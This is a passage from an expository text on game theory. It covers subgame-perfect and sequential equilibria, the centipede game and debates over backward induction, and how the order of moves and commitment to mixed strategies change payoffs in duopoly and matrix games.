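The equilibria of this subgame give player 1 a payoff of 8, 7 or 6. Each is more than the 5 he could take instead, so he plays on in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. But the full game also has Nash equilibria in which he takes the 5. If player 2 plans to pick L or C with equal probability, he would average 4 from U and 3.5 from D, so he takes the 5 and she never has to carry out her plan. If he played on and chose U, she would want to play L every time.

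Selten proved that every finite game tree with perfect recall has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Step-by-step replacement works because it leaves no player able to gain by deviating. If some player could, there would be a smallest subgame in which this was possible. Since no smaller subgame inside it allows a gain, the gain would have to come from the choices at its start, and the modeller has already made sure that those are best given what follows.

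### An empty threat without a subgame

The entrant can now choose between two kinds of entry, Large and Small. The incumbent must set its prices before it knows which kind it faces, so its two nodes lie in one information set, labelled c.

```
Entrant
├── Out ────> (0, 4)
├── Large ──> Incumbent (set c)
│             ├── Accommodate ──> (2, 2)
│             └── Fight ────────> (−1, 1)
└── Small ──> Incumbent (set c)
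              ├── Accommodate ──> (1, 3)
              └── Fight ────────> (−2, 2)
```

Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 after either kind of entry, so the threat to fight is still empty. Out and Fight is still a Nash equilibrium, because an entrant that expects a fight would lose 1 or 2 by coming in. This time it is also subgame perfect. The incumbent's two nodes share an information set, so no subgame can start at either one. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

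Hillas and Kohlberg use a game with the same structure to make this point. Selten himself had already conceded, in his 1975 paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, that his 1965 definition leaves difficulties in unreached parts of a game and that calling it "perfect" had been premature.

### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with the problem by adding beliefs. At every information set, the modeller specifies how likely the mover thinks each node is. A sequential equilibrium consists of behaviour strategies together with these beliefs, and it has to meet two conditions:

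- Sequential rationality: at every information set, the mover's strategy is the best one from there on, given the mover's beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- Consistency: the beliefs are limits of those that would result if players made small mistakes, as the mistakes become ever rarer.

Let $\mu$ be the probability that the incumbent assigns to Large after seeing entry. Its expected payoffs are

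$$\text{Accommodate: } 2\mu + 3(1-\mu) = 3 - \mu, \qquad \text{Fight: } \mu + 2(1-\mu) = 2 - \mu.$$

Accommodating is better for the incumbent by 1 whatever $\mu$ is, so the incumbent accommodates in every sequential equilibrium. This rules out the empty threat, and the entrant chooses Large and gets 2.

That argument does not use consistency, but consistency matters in games where the best choice depends on the beliefs. At information sets that play reaches, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by the usual rules of probability. At other information sets, those rules would require dividing by zero, so the definition brings in mistakes. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but chooses Large by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ and Small with probability $2\varepsilon$. The incumbent then assigns probability $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon) = 1/3$ to Large, and this stays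 the same as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Other patterns of mistakes lead to other beliefs, so any $\mu$ is consistent with Out in this tree.

Suppose the incumbent's payoff from fighting Small entry rises from 2 to 4. Fighting now gives it $4 - 3\mu$ on average, which is at least as good as $3 - \mu$ when $\mu$ is no more than 1/2. With the belief of 1/3, Out and Fight becomes a sequential equilibrium. This belief looks odd, though, because the entrant does better with Large than with Small whether or not the incumbent fights. If the modeller redraws the tree so that the entrant first picks Out or In and then picks Large or Small, the part after In is a subgame. Its only equilibrium is Large and Accommodate, so the threat fails again. Hillas and Kohlberg use a similar pair of trees to show how much sequential equilibrium can depend on the way a tree is drawn, which is one reason theorists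 disagree about whether a payoff table is enough to identify such solutions.

Game theorists have also disagreed about the consistency condition. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are always "structurally consistent", meaning roughly that a player could derive them from some alternative hypothesis about the strategies in use. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) found a flaw in this justification and thought it cast doubt on the condition. Hillas and Kohlberg are less worried, pointing to 1994 work by Kohlberg and Reny that derives consistency from the idea that watching an identical situation would not change players' expectations about how people play.

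Selten's 1975 solution, perfect equilibrium, uses mistakes more directly. Each choice must be best against both the equilibrium strategies and nearby strategies in which every action has some chance of being played by mistake. Every perfect equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, and the two solutions give the same strategies except for unusual combinations of payoffs.

### The centipede game

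In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. Stopping ends the game. The version used here has six stages, and if nobody stops, the payoffs are (8, 6).

| Stage | Mover | Payoffs if the mover stops | Mover's payoff from passing, if the other player stops next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 3, 5 | 4 |
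| 5 | Player 1 | 6, 4 | 5 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 5, 7 | 6 (the game ends at 8, 6) |

At stage 6, player 2 gets 7 by stopping and 6 by passing, so she stops. Player 1 expects this at stage 5, where he would get 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so he stops too. At every earlier stage, the mover likewise expects the other player to stop next and would lose 1 by passing. Backward induction therefore has player 1 stop at stage 1, for payoffs of (2, 0). Both players would get more if the game ended at stage 3 or later.

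Every Nash equilibrium ends the same way, so the result doesn't depend on an empty threat. At the last stage that play reaches with any probability, the mover must stop for certain. If that stage came after the first, the player who moved just before would have gained 1 by stopping, so play should not have got that far. The last stage reached must therefore be the first. Nash equilibrium does leave some freedom in the plans for stages that play never reaches. Player 2 only has to stop at stage 2 with a probability of at least two-thirds to make passing unattractive at stage 1.

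The game comes from *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981). Rosenthal doubted that sensible people would play this way, and he asked people about a simpler game. Player 1 can take $x$ dollars or let player 2 decide whether both get nothing or player 1 gets a million dollars and player 2 gets one dollar. If player 2 is certain to prefer a dollar to nothing, player 1 should refuse any $x$ below a million. Most of the people Rosenthal asked would have settled for less, even when he described player 2 as very sensible. He concluded that players should assign probabilities to later moves, as they would for chance events, and then work backward.

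He tried this out on his centipede with a simple rule. Everyone expects the mover at any stage to make the better choice with probability $0.5 + 0.4D$, up to a maximum of 1, where $D$ is the difference between the mover's expected payoffs from the two choices. Applied to the six-stage game, the rule gives these figures:

| Stage | Mover's payoff from stopping | Average payoff from passing | Probability of passing |
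|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 6.00 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.30 | 22% |
| 4 | 5 | 4.64 | 36% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.01 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.45 | 68% |
| 1 | 2 | 3.04 | 92% |

A 10% chance of an error at the last stage is enough to make passing the better choice from stage 3 back to stage 1. The 0.4 in the rule is arbitrary, as Rosenthal admits, but the way in which small doubts build up over the stages doesn't depend on the exact figure. (Laboratory subjects often pass too.)

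### The objection from a surprising move

Rosenthal's players allow for error from the start. A deeper objection to backward induction applies even if all players begin the game convinced that the others are rational. Player 2 moves only if player 1 has passed, which he would not have done according to backward induction. Yet she is supposed to use backward induction to predict his next move.

If she thinks he will pass again at stage 3 with probability $r$, she expects $2(1-r) + 5r = 2 + 3r$ from passing now and stopping at stage 4. This is more than the 3 she gets by stopping now if $r$ is above 1/3, which she could plausibly believe because he has just passed once. Player 1 can anticipate this. If he thinks she will pass at stage 2 with probability above 1/3, he expects to gain by passing at stage 1 and stopping at stage 3, so his surprising move could have been rational.

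In *King of the Hill*, Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016) trace most of this argument to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, and its full form to Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny in the mid-1980s. Ken Binmore questioned backward induction on similar grounds in 1987. He later wrote that theorists generally accepted his claim that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the predicted path.

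Reny and Cristina Bicchieri also gave a logical version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains with a three-stage centipede. This is like the first three stages of the game above, with payoffs of (3, 5) if nobody stops. Player 1, if rational, would stop at stage 3. If player 2 is rational and knows that player 1 is too, she would stop at stage 2. If player 1 knows all this about her, he stops at stage 1. These few layers of knowledge are enough to show that the game ends at once. But if player 2 also knows what player 1 knows, she can work out that he will stop at stage 1 and that she will never move. If she does get to move, something she "knew" must be false, and the argument doesn't determine which part she should give up.

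Reny (1995) argues in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* that players can rationally depart from the subgame-perfect solution even if they all begin by believing that the others are rational and that the others share this belief. This can happen if the shared belief can break down later, as it does under some courses of play in the game Reny studies. The earlier *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria* (Reny, 1992) weakens sequential rationality, because it is hard to justify assuming sequential rationality in subgames that players can reach only by violating it.

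Hillas and Kohlberg offer a partial defence. Suppose player 1 can take 3 immediately or enter a subgame where he can get no more than 2. Entering would be foolish whatever player 2 would then think of him. But they acknowledge that this argument is less convincing when a player has to work out what would follow a move to see that it is irrational. The centipede is such a case, since a player who passes at stage 1 could end up with 8.

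### Aumann's defence

Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that in a game of perfect information where no player is indifferent between different endings, common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, and only true things can be known. A player is rational if, at every node where they move, they know of no other strategy that would do better from there. This includes nodes that the players know they will not reach.

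Capretta checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, and it is not in dispute. Critics question how Aumann's model treats nodes that play does not reach. In the model, player 2 considers what she would do at stage 2 while still knowing that play will not get there, so she never has to explain how play could have reached that stage.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that assumptions about unreached nodes are unnecessary for the centipede. It is enough that at the start of play the players have common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the nodes that play reaches. His six-stage game is the one above with 1 added to each of player 2's payoffs, which changes nobody's choices.

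The argument runs forward. If stage 4 is the latest stage reached by any course of play that fits the assumption, the players know from the start that play will never reach stage 5. So when player 1 passes at stage 3, he knows that player 2 will stop at stage 4 and leave him with 3, although he could have had 4 by stopping. Passing is therefore an irrational choice at a node that play did reach, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every stage after the first. The argument doesn't depend on what player 2 would conclude from a surprising move, because the assumption excludes such moves.

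This answers the objection that Aumann's conclusion undermines its own premises, at least for the centipede game. In other games, common knowledge of rationality only at the nodes that are reached does not generally produce the backward-induction outcome. The result also doesn't settle what a player should do if the surprise happens anyway, which is what Binmore's claim was about.

The choice between Aumann's assumptions and the critics' can change the predicted outcome. Joseph Halpern illustrated this with a three-move game, based on work by Robert Stalnaker, in which the players revise what they know after a surprise. Each player gets 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops next, 0 if Ann stops at the third move, and 3 if she continues. By backward induction, both continue to the end. But suppose that if Ann didn't stop at once, Bob would think she might later choose 0 over 3. Stopping for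 1 would then be rational for him by the model's standard, since he wouldn't know that continuing would do better. Ann knows he would stop, so she takes the 2. Each player would choose rationally at every node, given what he or she would know there, and all of this is common knowledge before play.

Aumann's model judges every choice by what the players know at the start, while Stalnaker's allows their knowledge to differ at each node. Backward induction works in the second setting only if players still expect rational choices later in the game after seeing an unexpected move. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Winter, 1994) identifies the minimal condition within Aumann's framework: each player must know that the players are rational at later nodes, but need not know this about earlier ones. Player 2 can then regard the pass at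 stage 1 as a lapse and still expect player 1 to stop at stage 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is easier to accept after one deviation than after several. By stage 4, player 2 has seen player 1 pass twice and must still expect him to stop next time.

### Common strong belief in rationality

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, replaced knowledge with beliefs that can turn out to be wrong, and stated an explicit assumption about how players revise them. A player strongly believes something if he or she is certain of it at the start and remains certain as long as the moves so far are consistent with it. When the other player makes a surprising move, the player attributes to them the most sophisticated reasoning that could still have led to it.

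In the centipede, a rational player 2 would stop at stage 6. A player 1 who strongly believes that she is rational would stop at stage 5. A player 2 who strongly believes that he reasons in this way would stop at stage 4, and after three more steps player 1 stops at stage 1. The difference from Aumann's account is that player 2 now has an explanation ready if he passes:

| Stage reached | Best explanation of player 1's passing | What player 2 does |
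|---|---|---|
| 2 | He thought she would pass at stage 2, and he means to stop at stage 3 | Stops |
| 4 | He thought she would pass at stage 4, and he means to stop at stage 5 | Stops |
| 6 | He thought she would pass at stage 6 | Stops |

All of these explanations make player 1 wrong about player 2 but still rational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that, in games of perfect information where no player is indifferent between any two endings, enough layers of strong belief in rationality always lead to the backward-induction outcome. They illustrated this with a four-stage centipede game and called the assumptions about how players revise their beliefs "rather strong". The theory rules out a player 2 who decides that someone who has passed twice will probably pass a third time, even though she isn't making an obvious mistake.

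The theorem covers the outcome but not what players would do off the predicted path, as an example of Reny's shows. It has four stages with the same order of moves, stopping payoffs of (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and (4, 0) if nobody stops. By backward induction, every mover would stop. Player 2 would stop at stage 2 because she expects player 1 to stop at stage 3. But it would be irrational for player 1 to pass up 3 at stage 1 and then stop for 2 at stage 3. His first pass makes sense only if he hopes to get 4 by passing all the way. Player 2 should therefore expect him to pass at stage 3, so she passes at stage 2 and plans to stop at stage 4, where she gets 3. Player 1 foresees that he can't get 4 and stops at stage 1. Backward induction gives the same outcome, but it has player 2 planning to stop at stage 2 instead of passing.

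The theorem also requires a model that includes every belief the players could hold about each other. If some beliefs are missing, a player may find no rational explanation for a surprising move and could then expect anything afterwards. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) studied what happens across all such models. In an earlier version, they attributed the missing beliefs to context, such as a shared understanding that no sensible person would ever make a certain move. They found that such a context can allow outcomes that the unrestricted theory rules out.

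Backward induction is easier to justify when each player moves only once. A surprising move then gives no reason to doubt what the same player will do later, because that player has no later moves. According to Dufwenberg and Van Essen, Itai Arieli and Aumann proved in 2015 that in such games common strong belief in rationality implies the whole backward-induction solution, including the choices off the path.

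In Dufwenberg and Van Essen's example, hungry lions stand in line in front of a sleeping lamb. The first lion may eat the lamb, but a lion that eats turns into a sleeping lamb, which the next lion may then eat. Each lion would most like to eat and survive, and would rather go hungry than be eaten. With three lions, the last would eat because nobody stands behind it. The second would therefore hold back, so the first can safely eat. With four lions, the first holds back, and in general the lamb gets eaten only if the number of lions is odd. In a version with payoffs of 8 for eating and surviving, 4 for going hungry and 0 for being eaten, following backward induction is still a lion's best choice as long as each later lion follows it with a probability of at least one half.

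## Checking whether the order of moves changes the payoffs

A modeller is often unsure who moves first, or whether the second player will see the first move. Sometimes this makes no difference to the payoffs, and the modeller can check by solving the game three times.

1. Solve the game with simultaneous moves, and note what each player gets in every Nash equilibrium, including the mixed ones.
2. Let player A move first and let player B see the action before replying. Solve this tree by backward induction.
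3. Let B move first, with A seeing the action, and solve again.
4. Compare each player's payoffs across the three versions. If they are the same, the order can't change the prediction. If they differ, the modeller has to find out what the real order is and what the second player sees.

The payoff table has all the numbers needed to solve the game with either player moving first. If the row player moves first, the column player will choose their best reply to whichever row is played, so the row player picks the row where that reply gives the row player the highest payoff. If the column player moves first, the same method applies with the roles swapped. If a player has two equally good replies, both need to be checked.

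### Three small games

In matching pennies, moving second instead of first changes a player's payoff from the worst possible to the best. One player, the matcher, wins a penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they don't. If the matcher goes first, the other player sees her coin and shows the opposite side, so she loses a penny. If she goes second, she copies the coin she sees and wins a penny. If they move at the same time, both players choose at random and each averages 0.

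In the battle of the sexes, a match gives 2 to the player whose favourite is chosen and 1 to the other, and a mismatch gives both 0. If one player moves first, she picks her own favourite, and the other matches her because 1 is more than 0. If they move simultaneously, there are three equilibria. Both choose the first player's favourite, both choose the second's, or each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. In this mixed equilibrium, picking your own favourite gives 2 with probability 1/3, and picking the other player's gives 1 with probability 2/3, so either choice averages 2/3. The players fail to match five times in nine. Players who would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium both gain if either moves first, because even the second mover gets 1 instead of an average of 2/3.

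In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning it gives a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does. A second mover who has seen the other player cooperate still gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so he defects. The first mover expects this and defects too. Both players get 1 in all three versions.

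The table also includes the entry game, where an incumbent that goes first binds itself to fight.

| Game and player | Moving first | Moving at once | Moving second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, matcher | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes, either player | 2 | 2, 1 or 2/3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, either player | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entry game, entrant | 2 | 2 or 0 | 0 |
| Entry game, incumbent | 4 | 2 or 4 | 2 |

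In 1991 Rosenthal proposed a test of equilibria based on this kind of comparison. As Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) explain in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, an equilibrium of the simultaneous game is "commitment-robust" if it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of both sequential versions, with the first mover free to commit to a mixed strategy. Rosenthal thought that equilibria that fail the test are questionable if the rules leave the players some flexibility. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes, but none of the three equilibria in the battle of the sexes does, because each player, moving first, would lead the other to a different one.

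### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a player never gains by moving first when the opponent can see the move. Let $a(i,j)$ be the row player's payoff when she picks row $i$ and the column player picks column $j$. If she goes first, he answers with the column that leaves her the least, so she picks the row with the largest minimum. If he goes first, she answers with the row that gives her the most, so he picks the column with the smallest maximum.

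To compare the two results, take any row $i$ and any column $j$. The smallest entry in the row can't be larger than $a(i,j)$, which in turn can't be larger than the largest entry in the column:

$$\min_{j'} a(i,j') \le a(i,j) \le \max_{i'} a(i',j).$$

This is true for every row and column, including the row with the largest minimum and the column with the smallest maximum. Therefore

$$\max_i \min_j a(i,j) \le \min_j \max_i a(i,j).$$

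The left side is the row player's payoff if she goes first, and the right side is her payoff if she goes second. In matching pennies, these are −1 and 1.

The two sides are equal if the table has a saddle point, an entry that is both the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Here are the row player's payoffs in a game with a saddle point at Middle and Centre:

| Row player | Left | Centre | Right |
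|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Down | 0 | 2 | 8 |

If the row player goes first, she picks Middle and gets 3, since Up or Down would leave her with 0. If the column player goes first, he picks Centre and holds her to 3, since Left would let her take 7 and Right would let her take 8. If they move at once, Middle and Centre are best replies to each other, so she gets 3 again. The order doesn't change the payoffs, even though neither player has a dominant strategy, because seeing the other's saddle-point action gives neither player a reason to change their own.

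The same argument works for any saddle point with payoff $v$. If the row player goes first and chooses the saddle point's row, she gets at least $v$, so the max-min is at least $v$. If the column player goes first and chooses the saddle point's column, the row player gets at most $v$, so the min-max is at most $v$. Since the max-min can't exceed the min-max, both equal $v$.

Matching pennies has no saddle point in pure strategies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one in mixed strategies. If $x$ and $y$ are mixed strategies and $a(x,y)$ is the row player's average payoff,

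$$\max_x \min_y a(x,y) = \min_y \max_x a(x,y).$$

This common number is the value of the game. The order of moves no longer matters, as long as the second player sees only the first player's probabilities, not the action drawn. The matcher can announce that she will toss a fair coin without lowering her expected payoff. In Myerson's card game, player 1 could tell player 2 how often he bluffs in equilibrium and still win as much on average, whether player 2 met every raise or none.

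Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this arrangement to explain what it means to play such a game well. They set up two auxiliary games. In each, one player chooses a mixed strategy, and the other learns its probabilities, but not the result of the draw, before choosing. The second player then has an ordinary maximisation problem. The first player does too, because they can work out the reply to any choice they make.

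Leonardos and Melolidakis show that commitment also has no value in some games that are not zero-sum. This holds when a change of strategy that raises a player's own payoff never raises the other player's, and a change that leaves the player's own payoff the same also leaves the other's the same. The follower's best reply is then always the worst one for the leader, as in a zero-sum game, and the leader gets the same payoff as in every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

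### Competing in quantities

Two firms sell identical goods and have no costs. If they produce $Q$ units between them, the price is $12 - Q$. Economists name the version with simultaneous choices after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed competition of this kind in 1838. Firm 1's profit is

$$q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2),$$

which is largest when $q_1 = (12 - q_2)/2$. Firm 2's best reply has the same form, so in equilibrium both firms produce 4. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

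In the sequential version, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, firm 1 chooses its output and firm 2 sees it before replying. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will produce $(12 - q_1)/2$, which makes the price $(12 - q_1)/2$ as well. Firm 1's profit is therefore

$$\frac{q_1(12 - q_1)}{2},$$

which is largest at $q_1 = 6$. Firm 2 produces 3 and the price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. With firm 2 in the lead, the profits are reversed.

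As in the entry game, the result depends on firm 1, the leader, being unable to change its output later. Once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 would earn the most, 20.25, by producing 4.5. If firm 2 thought that firm 1 could still cut back, firm 2 would produce more than 3, and the two firms would end up at 4 each. The result also depends on firm 2 seeing firm 1's output exactly, as *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) points out.

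In this game the follower knows more than it would if both firms moved at once, but it earns 9 instead of 16. A lecture summary from Open Yale Courses explains that extra information can hurt a player if the others know the player will have it and change their behaviour because of it. If firm 2 could prove that it would not look at firm 1's output before choosing its own, firm 1 would have no reason to produce more than 4.

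A firm may be able to commit only to a range of outputs. Suppose firm 1 can build a plant that must produce at least 5 units, and firm 2 sees the plant but not the exact output. Firm 1 would prefer to produce less than 5, so it would produce exactly 5. Firm 2 would produce 3.5, and firm 1 would earn 17.5, between the 16 from simultaneous moves and the 18 from full commitment. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) proves that the leader's payoff stays between the Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs if her options divide all her possible actions into separate intervals. With other sets of options, she can earn less than her lowest Cournot payoff.

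### Competing in prices

Now suppose that the firms choose prices, and that their products differ enough for some customers to stay with the dearer one. Eight customers each buy one unit. Firm 1 sells $4 - p_1 + p_2$ units and firm 2 sells $4 - p_2 + p_1$, again with no costs. Firm 1's profit is

$$p_1(4 - p_1 + p_2),$$

and its best reply is $p_1 = (4 + p_2)/2$. With simultaneous moves both firms charge 4, sell 4 units and earn 16, as they did when they chose quantities.

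If firm 1 sets its price first, it expects firm 2 to charge $(4 + p_1)/2$. Firm 1's profit is then $p_1(6 - p_1/2)$, which is largest at a price of 6. Firm 2 responds by charging 5. Firm 1 sells 3 units and earns 18, while firm 2 sells 5 units and earns 25.

| What the firms choose | Choices at once | Profit each | Leader's choice | Leader's profit | Follower's choice | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
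| Quantities | 4 and 4 | 16 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| Prices | 4 and 4 | 16 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 25 |

The leader gains 2 in both cases. It can't do worse than 16, because it could always have chosen 4 and the follower would have replied with 4. The follower's result depends on how best replies slope. When firms compete in quantities, best replies slope downward, so a firm that expects its rival to produce one more unit cuts its own output by half a unit. Each firm wants the other to produce less, so the leader produces more than it would with simultaneous moves, and the follower responds by producing less.

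When firms compete in prices, best replies slope upward. A firm that expects its rival to charge 1 more raises its own price by 0.5. Each firm wants the other to charge more, so the leader sets a high price to encourage the follower to raise its own. The follower raises its price by less and takes some of the leader's customers. Both firms are better off than with simultaneous moves, but each would rather follow than lead. In 1985 the economist Esther Gal-Or found that, in games between two identical players, the leader earns more than the follower if the follower's best replies slope downward, and less if they slope upward.

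As in the example, the follower in a broad class of symmetric games earns either less than it would from simultaneous moves or more than the leader. Bernhard von Stengel proved this in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (2010). His proof covers games that have a single symmetric equilibrium and in which a player who always makes the best reply either always gains or always loses when the other player's choice increases.

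If the leader moves in the direction that hurts the follower, as with quantities, the follower earns less than in the simultaneous game. With prices, the leader moves in the direction that helps the follower, and the follower moves the same way but not as far. In the example above, the follower faces a rival price of 6, while the leader faces only 5. The follower is also making its best reply, which the leader is not, since the best reply to 5 would be 4.5, so the follower earns more than the leader.

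Real players may respond less sharply to their position than these calculations suggest. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) reports an experiment in which three players invested in a contest, either all at once, in two stages or one after another. Investments differed less between positions than the theory predicted, and sometimes not at all. Later movers could have earned more on average by investing less than the first movers. They may have chosen not to because they disliked ending up with less than the others, and matching the first mover's investment makes the payoffs equal. They may also have wanted to retaliate against a first mover who seemed too aggressive.

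### Committing to a mixed strategy

A leader can sometimes do better by committing to probabilities instead of a single action. In this game the row player's payoff comes first:

| Row player | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

With simultaneous moves, the row player picks Top because it gives her 1 more than Bottom in either column. The column player therefore picks Left, and the row player gets 2. If she can commit to Bottom and show him that she has done so, he picks Right and she gets 3. She gains by committing to a strategy she would never choose in the simultaneous game. Committing doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma because the follower also has a dominant strategy and plays it whatever the leader does.

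She can do better still by committing to a mix. The column player's average payoff is the probability of Top if he picks Left, and the probability of Bottom if he picks Right. He picks Right whenever Bottom is the more likely of the two. If she plays Top with probability 0.49 and Bottom with probability 0.51, she gets

$$0.49 \times 4 + 0.51 \times 3 = 3.49.$$

With an even mix, the row player gets 3.5, provided that the column player still picks Right when he is indifferent. His payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the same game, with 1 subtracted from each of the row player's payoffs, and shows that this outcome is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the column player picked Left at the even mix, the row player would have no best commitment. A probability of 0.501 on Bottom would be better than 0.51, and 0.5001 would be better still,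 but 0.5 would be worse.

Committing to a mix is different from tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to, because after a coin toss the column player sees the chosen action before he replies. The row player then gets 2 from Top and 3 from Bottom, an average of 2.5, so she would do better to commit to Bottom outright. The even mix helps her because he knows the odds but not the action when he replies.

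This can happen when a follower has watched the leader for a long time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that followers can sometimes observe how often a leader takes each action without seeing the action in their own case. For example, a smuggler who watches a border crossing for months may learn that inspectors open one truck in five, but not whether they will open his. Conitzer notes that several real security operations have used such strategies.

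### Why a mixed commitment can't hurt

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in a finite two-player game, apart from some cases with ties, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in every Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player which action to take. Neither player can gain by ignoring the advice if the other follows it. In the battle of the sexes, the mediator could toss a coin to choose between the two players' favourite outcomes, giving each player an average payoff of 1.5. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws the two actions independently, so a player learns nothing about the other's action from their own advice.

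The proof takes a correlated equilibrium and finds a commitment that is at least as good for the leader:

1. Sort the mediator's draws by the advice that the follower receives. For each piece of advice $j$, let $x_j$ be the leader's mix of actions in the draws where the follower hears $j$.
2. The follower is willing to obey, so $j$ is a best reply to $x_j$.
3. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average of what she gets from each $x_j$ against $j$. At least one of these payoffs must be as high as the average.
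4. The leader dismisses the mediator and commits to that $x_j$. The follower can do no better than reply with $j$.

In the battle of the sexes, the leader gets 2 when the mediator advises the follower to pick the leader's favourite and 1 otherwise. If the leader instead commits to her favourite, she gets 2 every time.

The follower may have another best reply to $x_j$ that is worse for the leader. As in the example with Top and Bottom, she can usually change her mix slightly so that $j$ becomes his only best reply. She can make this change small enough to lose as little as she likes, so in equilibrium he has to choose the best reply that is better for her.

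This fails if the follower has two strategies that always give him the same payoff, because no change in the leader's mix will make him prefer one of them. It can also fail if one of his strategies is sometimes as good as another and otherwise worse. The leader's equilibrium payoffs then form a range. The lowest payoff in the range is at least as high as her lowest Nash payoff, and the highest is at least as high as her highest Nash payoff, but the lowest can be less than she gets in her best Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. One difficulty is that the followers still play a game among themselves after the leader commits, and that game may have several equilibria.

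### Committing to a single action

A leader who can only commit to a pure strategy has no such guarantee. In matching pennies, she gets −1 by committing to heads or to tails, compared with 0 in the simultaneous game. The proof fails at its last step because the $x_j$ she needs may be a mixed strategy, and a follower who sees her action can reply to the action she draws from it. If the simultaneous game has a pure equilibrium, she can commit to her part of it and get at least that payoff, as long as the follower has only one best reply. But she may still get less than she would in a mixed equilibrium.

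A pure commitment that is better for the leader than every Nash equilibrium is still not her best commitment. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium, as long as the game has none of the awkward ties. If the follower strictly prefers his reply $j$, the leader can move a little probability to any other action without changing his reply. If doing so never helps her, her action must already be a best reply to $j$, so the pair is an equilibrium. In the game with Top and Bottom, the row player can improve on committing to Bottom by moving probability to Top until the column player is about to switch.

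Leonardos and Melolidakis apply the theory to the usual version of the Traveler's Dilemma, where claims are whole numbers from 2 to 100 and the bonus and penalty are 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both travellers claim 2. A leader who commits to a single claim does best with 100. The follower then claims 99, and the leader gets 97. The best mixed commitment puts equal probability on 100, 99 and 97. The follower again claims 99, and each traveller averages $98\tfrac{1}{3}$. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that this outcome is much closer to what people do in experiments than the Nash equilibrium is.

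The order of moves alone makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but a leader does better if she can also commit to paying the follower. Suppose she commits to defecting and promises to pay him 1 if he cooperates. He then gets 1 whether he cooperates or defects, and a slightly larger payment would make him strictly prefer to cooperate. If he cooperates, she gets 3 and pays him 1, which leaves her with 2 instead of the 1 she gets when both defect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study such commitments and give an example in which the leader must commit to both an action and a payment to get more than 0.

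A modeller can draw any of these commitments as a game tree, but a tree for mixed commitments needs a separate branch for every possible mix, so even the game with Top and Bottom has infinitely many branches at the root. Conitzer accepts that solving this tree by subgame perfection gives the right answer, but argues that theorists should also study the best mixed commitment directly, as a solution of the original payoff table. The tree doesn't show that its first moves are mixtures of just two actions, and it obscures the link with zero-sum games, where the best mixed strategies to commit to are exactly the max-min strategies.

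## Modelling an order that is poorly observed or chosen by the players

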